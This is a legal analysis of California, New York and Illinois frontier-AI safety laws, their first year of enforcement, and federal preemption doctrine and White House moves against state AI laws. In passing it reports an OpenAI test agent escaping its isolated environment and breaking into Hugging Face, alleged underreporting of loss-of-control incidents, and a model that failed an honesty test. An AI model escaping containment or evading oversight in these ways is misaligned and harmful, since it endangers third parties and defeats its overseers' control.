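Suppose the company promises in its framework not to release a model that can give substantial help with biological weapons until outside testers have tried to defeat the model's safeguards. If its staff find in February that the new model has this capability, and the company releases it on March 1 without the outside tests, it has broken its framework. Each of the three attorneys general can then sue.

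If the transparency report also claims that outside testers examined the safeguards, the company has committed a second violation, because a large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance. For both violations, it could owe up to $2 million in California, and up to $4 million each in New York and Illinois if courts there treated the false statement as a subsequent violation. The $10 million total is 0.5% of the company's annual revenue and may be less than it would lose by delaying a major product.

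A company that made no promise about outside testing could lawfully release the same model if it reported its assessments honestly. A company that did make the promise could change it. The statutes allow 30 days to publish a material change to the framework and a justification for it, so the company might drop the outside tests on February 25, release the model on March 1 and publish the change in late March. A court might object if the old framework was still on the website on release day, because it would mislead readers about the company's rules. But drafters shouldn't rely on that, and could provide that no change takes effect until the developer publishes it.

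The statutes' good-faith exception protects only statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. It does not cover a developer's failure to follow its framework. A company that honestly misreads an ambiguous rule in its own framework may therefore have a defense against the charge of lying, but still owe a penalty for breaking the rule.

These provisions give developers a reason to keep their promises vague. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes an unusually precise promise that xAI made in August 2025, before SB 53 became law. The company said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Because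 California could now ask a court to enforce such a promise, a careful lawyer would probably advise the next developer not to publish a number.

### What California's legislature removed

The final amendments weakened SB 53. The committee's September 2025 analysis lists the changes and attributes them to "opposition concerns". The largest change removed the independent audit requirement, which would have started in 2030, two years later than Illinois's. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million.

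Other cuts reduced what the public and the state would learn. Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of the risks from internal use and could send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services instead. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection. The ban on false statements gained an exception for statements made in good faith, and some kinds of critical safety incident now counted only if they caused actual harm.

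The attorney general also lost the power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions to the legislature every year, starting by January 1, 2027. If better training methods make it possible to train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, the legislature will have to pass another bill to cover it.

SB 53 may not have needed these cuts to pass. The Senate had approved an earlier version 37 to 0, and the same Assembly committee had approved the bill 10 to 0. But Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 the year before despite its comfortable majorities, so the sponsors had good reason to worry about a veto. California's Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still opposed SB 53 unless it was amended further, while Anthropic supported it.

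### The first year of SB 53

California does not appear to have sought any penalties under SB 53 so far. The best-known allegations come from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, and most of them concern OpenAI.

The earliest dispute arose in February 2026 over a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's safety framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent behavior such as deception or sabotage of safety research. The Midas Project argued that the model had reached the "high" threshold and that OpenAI appeared to have released it without those safeguards, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also operate independently over long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune. SB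 53 doesn't specify whether a developer's own ambiguous rule should be read in the developer's favor, and a court may have to decide.

In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated California's AI safety law at least three times. OpenAI had published a new framework in May that promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four areas: cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6, first as a preview, and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI did assess the models under an older internal framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI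 said it was "confident" that it had complied.

This second complaint looks stronger than the one in February because it depends less on how a sentence is read. If OpenAI promised to assign tiers and didn't, it broke its framework. If it assigned them but left them out of its reports, it arguably failed to publish the required summaries. OpenAI's best defense is probably that its older assessments covered the same ground, though that would be hard to argue in the case of loss of control. Even a complete win for the state would establish only that OpenAI skipped steps it had chosen for itself. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Forlini.

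Google has faced similar criticism. Model Republic reports that users seem to have had access to an unannounced Google model for seven days while Google pointed to its evaluation of the previous model. If that happened after SB 53 took effect, the legal question would be whether the model counted as either new or "substantially modified", since both kinds require their own report.

State officials concluded that the most serious incident of the year did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities when an AI agent escaped from the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators at Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over five days, according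 to *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (IBTimes UK).

That conclusion is understandable because the statute counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, and this one exposed data. The late amendment that limited some categories to actual harm may have excluded it. Wiener told Pho's outlet that Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. OpenAI itself asked California in August to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

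A rule that covered only deployment would not have prevented the hack either, because the hack happened during testing and one of the models involved had not been released to the public.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the start of October. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models. On November 16 Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

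According to IBTimes UK, the complaint says OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, though it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. No court has tested the allegations. Bonta also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

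Bonta's choice of older laws makes sense because he mainly wants court orders changing how a company tests its models, and SB 53's penalty clause provides for fines but does not mention such orders. The fines he is seeking are much smaller than SB 53's, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the fines would total only $200,000 per defendant, although it might count differently.

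From January 1, 2027, SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general to publish one on reports from whistleblowers. Both will be anonymized and aggregated, so the first ones may show how often developers reported incidents in the law's first year without identifying the models involved.

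## When federal law displaces a state safety rule

A state that wants to require more than disclosure and plans has to consider whether federal law already controls the subject. For now the law favors the states, because no federal frontier safety statute exists to displace theirs. Congress could change that with a single bill, so anyone drafting a state law should know how courts would interpret such a statute.

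### Four kinds of preemption

In express preemption, the simplest kind, Congress includes a clause in a statute barring states from regulating a subject, and a court decides what the clause covers. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) explains that courts also find implied preemption when a federal law has no such clause but its content or effect still excludes the state rule.

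*AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) gives two examples of clauses that expressly displace state law. One bars states from setting medical device requirements that differ from federal ones, so a state could not demand its own proof that a pacemaker is safe. The other, in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, barred states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services while Congress was also cutting federal rules on them. Congress can therefore stop states from regulating a subject and leave it largely unregulated, but it has to pass a law to do so. No federal statute contains such a clause for frontier AI.

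The tests for the three kinds of implied preemption appear in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), a case about nuclear power. Field preemption applies when federal regulation is so pervasive that Congress must have meant to leave states no room, or when an act of Congress touches a field in which the federal interest is dominant. The preempted field is usually narrower than the technology. Bullock points out that many state laws on nuclear plants survived even though the federal government controls radiation safety. Frontier AI has no comparable federal scheme, so there is no preempted field for a state law to enter.

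Impossibility preemption applies when nobody can obey both the state and the federal law. A state rule that delays a release does not create this problem, because no federal law orders a developer to release a model. A badly drafted evidence requirement might, because federal law restricts who may see certain information about nuclear weapons. A developer that tests whether its model reveals such information could not lawfully give the full results to a state official who lacks clearance. The three existing state laws avoid the conflict by allowing redactions for national security. A prior approval law would need a further provision, such as one accepting a federal agency's written finding in place of the secret results.

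Obstacle preemption is the broadest and least predictable kind. It applies when a state law gets in the way of the "full purposes and objectives of Congress", even if a company could obey both laws. According to the Congressional Research Service, a state law can do this by exceeding a federal ceiling, the most that Congress allows to be required. States may demand more if Congress sets only a floor. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), for example, the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over a car without airbags because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several safety devices.

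A developer arguing today that a state release standard obstructs a congressional purpose would probably cite the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which aims to keep the United States ahead in AI research. But the Act also aims for leadership in trustworthy AI, and it creates research programs without giving anyone a right to release a model, so it would be hard to describe a release standard as an obstacle to it.

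### The disputed presumption in favor of states

Courts have often begun by assuming that Congress did not mean to displace the states' police powers unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". This presumption helps a state when a federal statute is ambiguous, but its scope is in dispute. In *United States v. Locke* (2000), the Supreme Court did not apply it to state rules for oil tankers, because the federal government had long regulated shipping. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Court did not apply it where Congress had written an express preemption clause, and looked only at the clause's wording.

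Both sides could use these cases in a dispute over AI. A state would describe its release rule as protection against mass death, one of the most traditional uses of the police power. A developer would answer that states have no long history of regulating general-purpose software sold nationwide. This argument matters little for now, because the presumption is a way of reading a federal statute and no relevant statute exists. It would matter if Congress passed a safety law without addressing state laws. If Congress included an express preemption clause, a state could not count on the presumption to narrow it.

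### Why federal silence is not enough

Developers might also argue that Congress and the White House have chosen to leave AI unregulated, and that state rules defeat that choice. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Puerto Rico Department of Consumer Affairs v. ISLA Petroleum* (1988). After federal price controls on petroleum had expired, oil companies claimed that Congress wanted a free market that states could not disturb. The Court found that no statute gave that wish legal force, and let Puerto Rico regulate.

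In a 2019 uranium case, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that "some brooding federal interest" should never be enough to preempt a state law, and that a litigant must point to the Constitution or a federal statute. *Plaintiff-Appellee's Citation of Supplemental Authorities* (2020), a letter from the law firm Sher Edling to an appeals court, quotes the passage. Only two other justices joined Gorsuch's opinion, but a majority adopted the same principle in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020) and added that federal officials' enforcement priorities do not preempt state law.

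Federal regulations can also preempt state law if Congress has authorized them. Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017) quotes the Supreme Court's statement that without such authority a federal agency "literally has no power to act", let alone displace a state's law. The guide also notes that an executive order must rest on a valid source of power. Executive Order 14365, President Trump's order against state AI laws, therefore displaces none of those laws by itself.

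The Senate's vote to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws helps the states a little. In *Pacific Gas*, the U.S. Supreme Court was reluctant to infer anything from Congress's failure to act, but thought it improper to read a statute in a way that Congress had considered and rejected. A developer that claimed existing federal law bars state AI rules would be asking for something close to the ban the Senate removed.

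### The argument from national security and foreign affairs

The federal government's power over foreign affairs comes from the Constitution, so a developer might invoke it to challenge a state safety rule even without a federal statute. The developer would argue that AI is central to military strength and to competition with China, and that a state should not be able to delay a model the country needs.

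Developers would probably cite *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) first. Massachusetts had restricted state agencies' purchases from companies that did business with Burma. Three months later, Congress imposed its own sanctions on Burma and let the president adjust them. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the state law because it weakened the president's bargaining position and penalized business that Congress had decided to allow.

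The Supreme Court went further in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). California required insurers to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, or lose their state licenses. Many of those policies had been sold to people the Nazis later murdered. The president had negotiated agreements with Germany and other countries to settle claims on such policies through a voluntary fund. The agreements did not mention state disclosure laws, but the Court held, 5 to 4, that California's law interfered with the president's policy. Since the law required only disclosure, the same argument could in theory apply to even the lowest level of AI regulation.

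Neither case fits a release rule well. *Crosby* depended on a sanctions statute, and *Garamendi* on formal agreements with other governments. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court refused to let President George W. Bush override Texas's criminal procedure by memorandum, even to comply with an international court's judgment, and described the power to settle foreign claims as narrow. A speech about beating China would be an even weaker basis for displacing state law than that memorandum. The state laws in *Crosby* and *Garamendi* were also aimed at events abroad, whereas a release standard concerns the safety of a product offered to the state's own residents.

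The argument has some legal support, though. In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), the Court struck down an Oregon inheritance law for intruding on foreign affairs, although no federal law conflicted with it. The Supreme Court has rarely used that doctrine since, but the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, relied on it in *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung* (2012) to strike down a law on insurance claims by victims of the Armenian genocide. A state would invite such a challenge if it set special rules for Chinese developers or included findings about the arms race in its law. It would be safer if it applied the same test to every developer and justified the rule by the danger to residents.

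Sales to the federal government are a more concrete problem. In *Leslie Miller v. Arkansas* (1956), the Supreme Court held that Arkansas could not require a federal contractor to get a state license before building at an Air Force base, because that would let the state review the federal government's choice of contractor. A requirement that a state approve models for the Pentagon would probably fail for the same reason. If a release condition uses the definition of "deploy" in current state laws, it should therefore exempt models supplied only to federal agencies.

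### California's nuclear moratorium

The law in *Pacific Gas* comes closer to demanding proof than any AI statute does. In 1976 California stopped certifying new nuclear plants until its Energy Commission found that a "demonstrated technology" existed for permanently disposing of high-level nuclear waste and that the federal government had approved it. The legislature could overrule the finding. A second provision required the commission to check, plant by plant, that there would be enough temporary storage for spent fuel.

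A reactor that runs out of room for its spent fuel has to shut down. By the time of the decision, about 8,000 metric tons of spent fuel had piled up nationally, mostly in pools designed for short-term storage, and the Court cited a projection of 72,000 tons by 2000.

Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison sued in 1978, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act preempted both provisions. They won in the trial court and lost on appeal. The U.S. Supreme Court first had to decide whether they had sued too early, since neither had an application pending. It agreed to rule on the moratorium because a plant took 12 to 14 years to build, and Pacific Gas & Electric had spent at least $10 million on one before filing its first notice with the state. It declined to rule on the storage provision because nobody knew whether the commission would ever find a plant's storage inadequate. By the same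 reasoning, a developer could probably challenge a flat ban on certain releases immediately, but if the state approved releases case by case, a court might make the developer wait for a refusal, or at least a real threat of one.

On the merits, the Court found that Congress had given the federal government control over radiation safety and left the states their old authority over electricity, including whether the public needed a plant and what it would cost. California's lawyers argued that a state could halt construction until the federal government had met the state's safety concerns. The Court rejected this argument and wrote that a moratorium "grounded in safety concerns falls squarely within the prohibited field."

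California won anyway because the Court accepted that the moratorium's purpose was economic. A legislative committee had called the waste problem "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related". Without a disposal site, storage could run out and reactors might close, leaving customers to pay for plants that produced nothing. The moratorium also left the safety of disposal methods to federal officials and required only that an approved method exist.

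The utilities had good reasons to doubt this account. Lawmakers had written the moratorium as an alternative to Proposition 15, a ballot measure whose text openly referred to harm to California's land and people, and the statute did not require regulators to consider the cost of disposal. The Court refused to look for a hidden motive. It said that legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons, and that a state that wanted to stop nuclear power could reject each plant on economic grounds anyway.

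The Court also rejected the claims that California's law conflicted with federal law. Federal regulators had decided to keep licensing reactors despite the waste problem, but the Court read that decision as permission to build, which a utility could decline to use. It agreed that Congress wanted to promote nuclear power, but not "at all costs", and found that Congress had left states enough authority to slow or stop nuclear development for economic reasons. In 1982 the Senate approved an amendment that would have ended the dispute by declaring that federal law satisfied conditions like California's, but the House removed it.

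All nine justices agreed on the result, which surprised many observers, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1983). Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, would also have let a state ban new nuclear plants out of fear of a meltdown. Blackmun wrote that Congress had made nuclear power available to the states without forcing them to accept it.

The case helps states that regulate AI because it shows that a state can hold back a technology the federal government is promoting, and that federal permission to sell something does not by itself create a conflict with state law. California needed an economic purpose only because the Atomic Energy Act had reserved nuclear safety regulation to the federal government. No federal law reserves safety regulation of frontier AI, so a state can openly say that it aims to prevent deaths.

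If Congress did take over AI safety, states would find it very hard to avoid preemption as California did, by arguing that its rule was not about safety. A rule based on whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is clearly about safety. States had also regulated electric utilities, which were local monopolies, for decades, but they have no such history with AI developers.

The United States still has no permanent repository for high-level waste, so a condition in the moratorium that looked temporary became an indefinite ban. Drafters of a release rule could also create an indefinite ban if they required evidence that nobody knows how to produce, such as proof that no altered copy of an open-weight model will ever be dangerous.

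### Virginia's uranium ban and the question of motive

The Supreme Court considered motive again 36 years later, in a case about Virginia's ban on uranium mining. In the late 1970s, prospectors had found the country's largest uranium deposit, about 119 million pounds of ore, under Coles Hill, Virginia. The state paused uranium mining in 1982, then extended the ban until it had a permit program, which it never created, according to Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's opinion, published by FindLaw.

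Federal law regulates the milling of uranium ore and the storage of the radioactive waste left over, but not mining on private land. Virginia banned uranium mining, and a company that wanted to mine there argued that the state was using its power over mining to control milling and waste storage, which were its real concern. In *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), six U.S. Supreme Court justices upheld the ban but did not agree on the reason.

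Gorsuch, writing for three of them, said that field preemption generally depends on "what the State did, not why it did it". He warned that if courts examined motives, they might have to question legislators under oath and could strike down one state's law while upholding an identical law elsewhere. Ginsburg, also writing for three, thought this went further than the case required. She found it enough that Congress had left private mining unregulated, whatever Virginia's reasons. Chief Justice John Roberts and two others dissented. They would have applied a test of purpose and effect, and they stressed that Virginia, unlike California in 1983, had not offered a "nonsafety rationale".

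Hammond (2019), in *Virginia's moratorium on uranium mining is not pre-empted*, concluded that the justices' views on legislative purpose were in flux. That uncertainty matters only once a federal law occupies some part of AI safety. Suppose Congress regulated the public release of frontier models but not their training. A state rule requiring certain tests before training would resemble Virginia's mining ban, because it would control an earlier step that Congress had left unregulated. A state release standard would be much closer to the federal rule, and even Gorsuch accepted that the Court in *Pacific Gas* had reason to examine motive where a state law came near a core federal power. Legislators who expect a federal statute should therefore avoid saying that their bill is meant to correct lax federal testing, because under Roberts's approach a challenger would quote such statements as evidence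 of the bill's purpose.

### A drug the federal government had approved

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the opioid painkiller Zohydro in October 2013, even though its outside advisers had voted 11 to 2 against approval. Massachusetts feared a wave of overdoses because the pills were easy to crush. In March 2014 Governor Deval Patrick declared a public health emergency, and the state banned the drug until it was satisfied that safeguards against abuse were adequate.

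In *Zogenix v. Patrick* (2014), a federal trial judge suspended the ban within weeks. She reasoned that Congress had given the FDA the job of making safe and effective drugs available, and that a state could not substitute its own judgment for the FDA's. Massachusetts then restricted how doctors and pharmacists handled the drug, which led to more litigation.

The case is weaker authority than its facts suggest, because it was an early ruling by one trial judge and no other court has to follow it. Legis1 (2026) reports that state restrictions on abortion medication are among the current disputes over how power to regulate drugs is divided between the federal government and the states. In *GenBioPro v. Raynes* (2025), the Fourth Circuit let West Virginia's abortion ban limit access to mifepristone, another FDA-approved drug.

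AI developers have no federal approval to rely on, because the government's voluntary early-access scheme does not certify models as safe to release. If Congress created a body that did, a state that blocked an approved model would be in the same position as Massachusetts. A state bill could reduce the risk of being displaced by accepting federal approval in place of state review, as current state laws already allow equivalent federal incident reports to replace state ones.

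### Pesticides and vehicle emissions

Federal pesticide law lets states restrict products that a federal agency has approved, something the judge in Massachusetts did not allow. A manufacturer must register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), but states may regulate the sale and use of registered products as long as they don't permit anything federal law forbids. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), the Supreme Court explained that a state may ban a pesticide if it finds an approved use unsafe. California requires its own registration before sale, and state scientists review the manufacturer's data, so a pesticide can need both federal and state approval.

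The same statute bars states from requiring different labels or packaging. Congress could divide AI regulation similarly, setting one national format for safety reports and letting states control release. But states have reason to judge pesticides differently because their crops, soil and groundwater differ. A frontier model poses much the same catastrophic risk in every state, which makes separate state approvals harder to justify to Congress.

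Congress gave California special authority over vehicle emissions and later took some of it back. The Clean Air Act forbids states to set emission standards for new cars or to require approval of a car's emissions before its first sale. But it requires the EPA to waive this ban for California, which regulated emissions before the federal government did. The EPA can deny a waiver only on specific grounds, such as a finding that the state has no compelling need for its own standards. With a waiver, California can bar manufacturers from selling a new model there until state officials have certified it. Other states may copy California's standards.

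In June 2025 President Trump signed three resolutions canceling waivers for California programs, including one that would have ended sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035. Congress had passed them under the Congressional Review Act, which provides a fast procedure for overturning agency rules, although the Government Accountability Office had advised that the waivers were not rules. California and ten other states sued the same day.

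States don't need a waiver to regulate AI today. If Congress offered one as part of a national AI law, it would be less dependable than it looked. California lost its vehicle emissions waivers after one election, even though manufacturers plan years ahead around its standards.

### Driverless cars

California's permits for driverless cars are the closest state example of prior approval for an AI system. A 2012 law requires manufacturers to get approval from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before the public can use their autonomous vehicles, and to complete whatever testing is needed to satisfy the department that the vehicles are safe. The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a human safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

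Federal law allowed California to require permits for self-driving cars. A state may not set a vehicle safety standard that differs from a federal standard on the same aspect of performance, but no federal standard covered how well software drives when California began issuing the permits. States had also long licensed drivers and controlled their own roads.

The permits let the state act quickly. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It said the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, in particular by not showing officials the footage of the dragging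 at first. Cruise disputed that. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The DMV acted in 22 days without having to win a lawsuit first. After the Hugging Face hack in July 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November and still has to persuade a judge. A state could use the DMV's method to suspend a model that runs on its developer's computers, but not one whose weights were already public. It could also copy the DMV's stages by approving a model for a few selected customers before the general public.

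The comparison between robotaxis and AI models is weakest on geography. A robotaxi in San Francisco operates in California, but a model that serves Californians may run in another state, which raises the separate question of how far a state's rules can reach. State rules for both are similarly exposed to preemption. If federal regulators set a standard for driving software, California could not enforce a different standard for the same aspect of performance, even if its permits had worked well.

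## Attempts by the White House and Congress to override state AI laws

After the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws in July 2025, the Trump administration began to work against those laws without Congress. Its actions have pressured states but have not overridden any state statute. Congress could override state statutes, and House members have so far published three proposals for doing so, ranging from a three-year bar on state rules about AI development to a federal minimum that states could exceed.

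### The December 2025 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on December 11, 2025. He called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and told federal agencies to act against state laws until Congress adopts one. The order does not change state law, so a developer sued under SB 53 could not use it as a defense.

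Trump gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list had to include laws that require models to alter truthful outputs, and laws that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The second category could cover the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, since all three require developers to publish reports. A state with a law on the list could face a lawsuit or lose federal money, though the listing itself would not invalidate the law.

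Once the list is published, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would also have 90 days to start considering a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. A valid FCC regulation would have more legal force than anything else in the order. But the FCC can regulate only what Congress has put under its authority, and its main statute covers communications by wire and radio. A state would therefore have a good argument that the agency has no power over how developers report on their models.

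The order also created a unit to sue states. Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026, with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). To win a lawsuit, the task force has to persuade a judge that the state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute or regulation.

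On November 5 the Justice Department folded the task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, named for the administration's term for AI, MeriTalk reported. The new body coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI, sorts out overlapping investigations and recommends priorities. MeriTalk's list of its duties does not include challenging state laws. The department can still bring such cases, and the order still directs it to, but the merger suggests that they have become a lower priority.

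### The threat to broadband money

The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program gives states federal money to extend internet service. Trump told the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the program's non-deployment funds, the money left for purposes other than building networks. He also told every agency to consider attaching a similar condition to its discretionary grants. A state that already had such a law could keep a grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the grant lasted.

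A state that refused would lose the money, but its law would remain in force. The state could also sue. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court held that Congress must clearly state the conditions on its grants to states, and that the conditions must relate to the program's purpose. Congress created BEAD to expand internet access, and a state would argue that nothing in the BEAD statute mentions AI safety.

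The order seems to account for this problem. It applies the funding condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law" and requires the Commerce Department to explain how a patchwork of AI laws threatens broadband projects. That explanation would be hard to apply to SB 53, which has almost nothing to do with building broadband networks. Six days after Trump signed the order, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts introduced a bill to block federal spending on carrying it out.

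### The FTC's theory of deception

Trump also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, to explain when that ban preempts state AI laws. The FTC missed its March deadline and published a proposed policy statement on July 1, "just hours before the holiday weekend" (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*).

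The FTC (2026) reasons that AI companies have led consumers to expect the most accurate answers their systems can give, so a company that secretly steers its model toward an ideological goal deceives its customers. If a state law forces a company to do this, the FTC says the law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". It gives Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as its example.

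A weakness in this argument is that a company can avoid deceiving people by telling them what it has done. Mondaq's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement On AI Accuracy And Preemption* (2026) explains that the FTC accepts truthful disclosure as a defense, although a line buried in the terms of service may not be enough. With a clear disclosure, a company could comply with both the state law and the federal ban on deception, which leaves little conflict to justify preemption.

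The statement was still a proposal at the end of November, and even a final version would not bind companies or courts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed it in comments to the FTC. It argued that the agency cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has left in place, and that the statement would itself violate the First Amendment by letting the agency decide which outputs are accurate enough (EFF, 2026). Noah Kenney, a consultant who also commented, told Stateline that the statement's real effect was "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption", according to Westword's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

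Frontier safety rules are mostly outside the FTC's theory because a model that openly refuses to help make a biological weapon has not given a false answer. Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) points out that the statement also does not prohibit limits that companies impose to prevent cyberattacks. The FTC would have little to object to in a release standard based on such safeguards.

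### Voluntary commitments

The administration has also obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, concluded on September 29, 2026. Six of the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to the December 3 Reuters article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline.

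The accord does not affect state law, because a company's promise to the White House is not federal law. The agreements that displaced California's insurance statute in *Garamendi* were with foreign governments, not companies. The accord may help states a little, because once the largest developers have hired outside auditors, they will find it harder to argue that Illinois's yearly audit is impractical.

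### The Colorado case

The administration has pursued its campaign in court mainly in Colorado. The state's 2024 law, SB 24-205, required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Only the attorney general could enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The legislature had already postponed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026.

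xAI sued on April 9. Besides its free speech and interstate commerce claims, it argued that the law was too vague, because it left key terms for the attorney general to define later. It also invoked the Equal Protection Clause, which restricts unequal treatment by the state, because the law exempted efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, according to Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*.

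On April 24 the Justice Department moved to join the case, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It later made a filing in Minnesota too. In Colorado, the Justice Department (2026) argued under the Equal Protection Clause that the law pushed companies to discriminate to avoid unequal results, and the court let it join the case.

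Trump's order had suggested that the department challenge state laws for burdening interstate commerce or conflicting with federal regulations, and either argument could have threatened frontier safety laws too. In Colorado, the department instead made an equal protection claim. That claim does not threaten SB 53 and its counterparts, which have no rules about race or sex, so even a complete victory would have had almost no bearing on California's law.

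Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung suspended enforcement at the parties' joint request, mainly because a pause would save everyone the cost of litigating. The court never ruled on the merits, and Chung did not find that xAI was likely to win. Press reports disagree about the date of the suspension, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) is dated April 27.

The order requires xAI to ask for a preliminary injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules. The injunction would suspend the law while the case continues. As worded, the order permanently bars the attorney general from investigating or penalizing any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the judge decides the injunction request. It also covers any replacement law that the legislature passed in the same session.

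The legislature replaced the Colorado AI Act with SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) says the new law removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It instead requires transparency, documentation and certain consumer rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions about people. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's suit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

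*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that Colorado proposed rules under the new law on August 11 and scheduled a hearing for October 26. Colorado will probably be unable to enforce the law when it takes effect, since the ban on enforcement lasts until after a ruling that xAI has not yet requested. The Justice Department may also have to drop or rewrite its claim, because the legislature repealed the duty the department challenged.

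Colorado would probably have weakened its AI law even without federal pressure or xAI's lawsuit. The legislature had already delayed the law in August 2025, before Trump issued his order, and a working group convened by Polis published a proposed amendment three weeks before xAI sued. The lawsuit may have made legislators hurry, since the session ended on May 13.

The stay is the more useful part of the case for a state planning a release standard. Eighteen days after the developer sued, it and the state agreed to pause enforcement, without a ruling on any constitutional question. A state that expects a long lawsuit could finish its rules before the law takes effect, so that a developer can't cite unfinished rules as a reason for a pause.

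### From a three-year ban to the FRONTIER Act

Congress has more power to override the states than the president does, but has not agreed on how to use it. After the 99 to 1 vote, supporters tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill and failed again, as Moriarty recounts. On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework, which has no legal force unless Congress enacts it.

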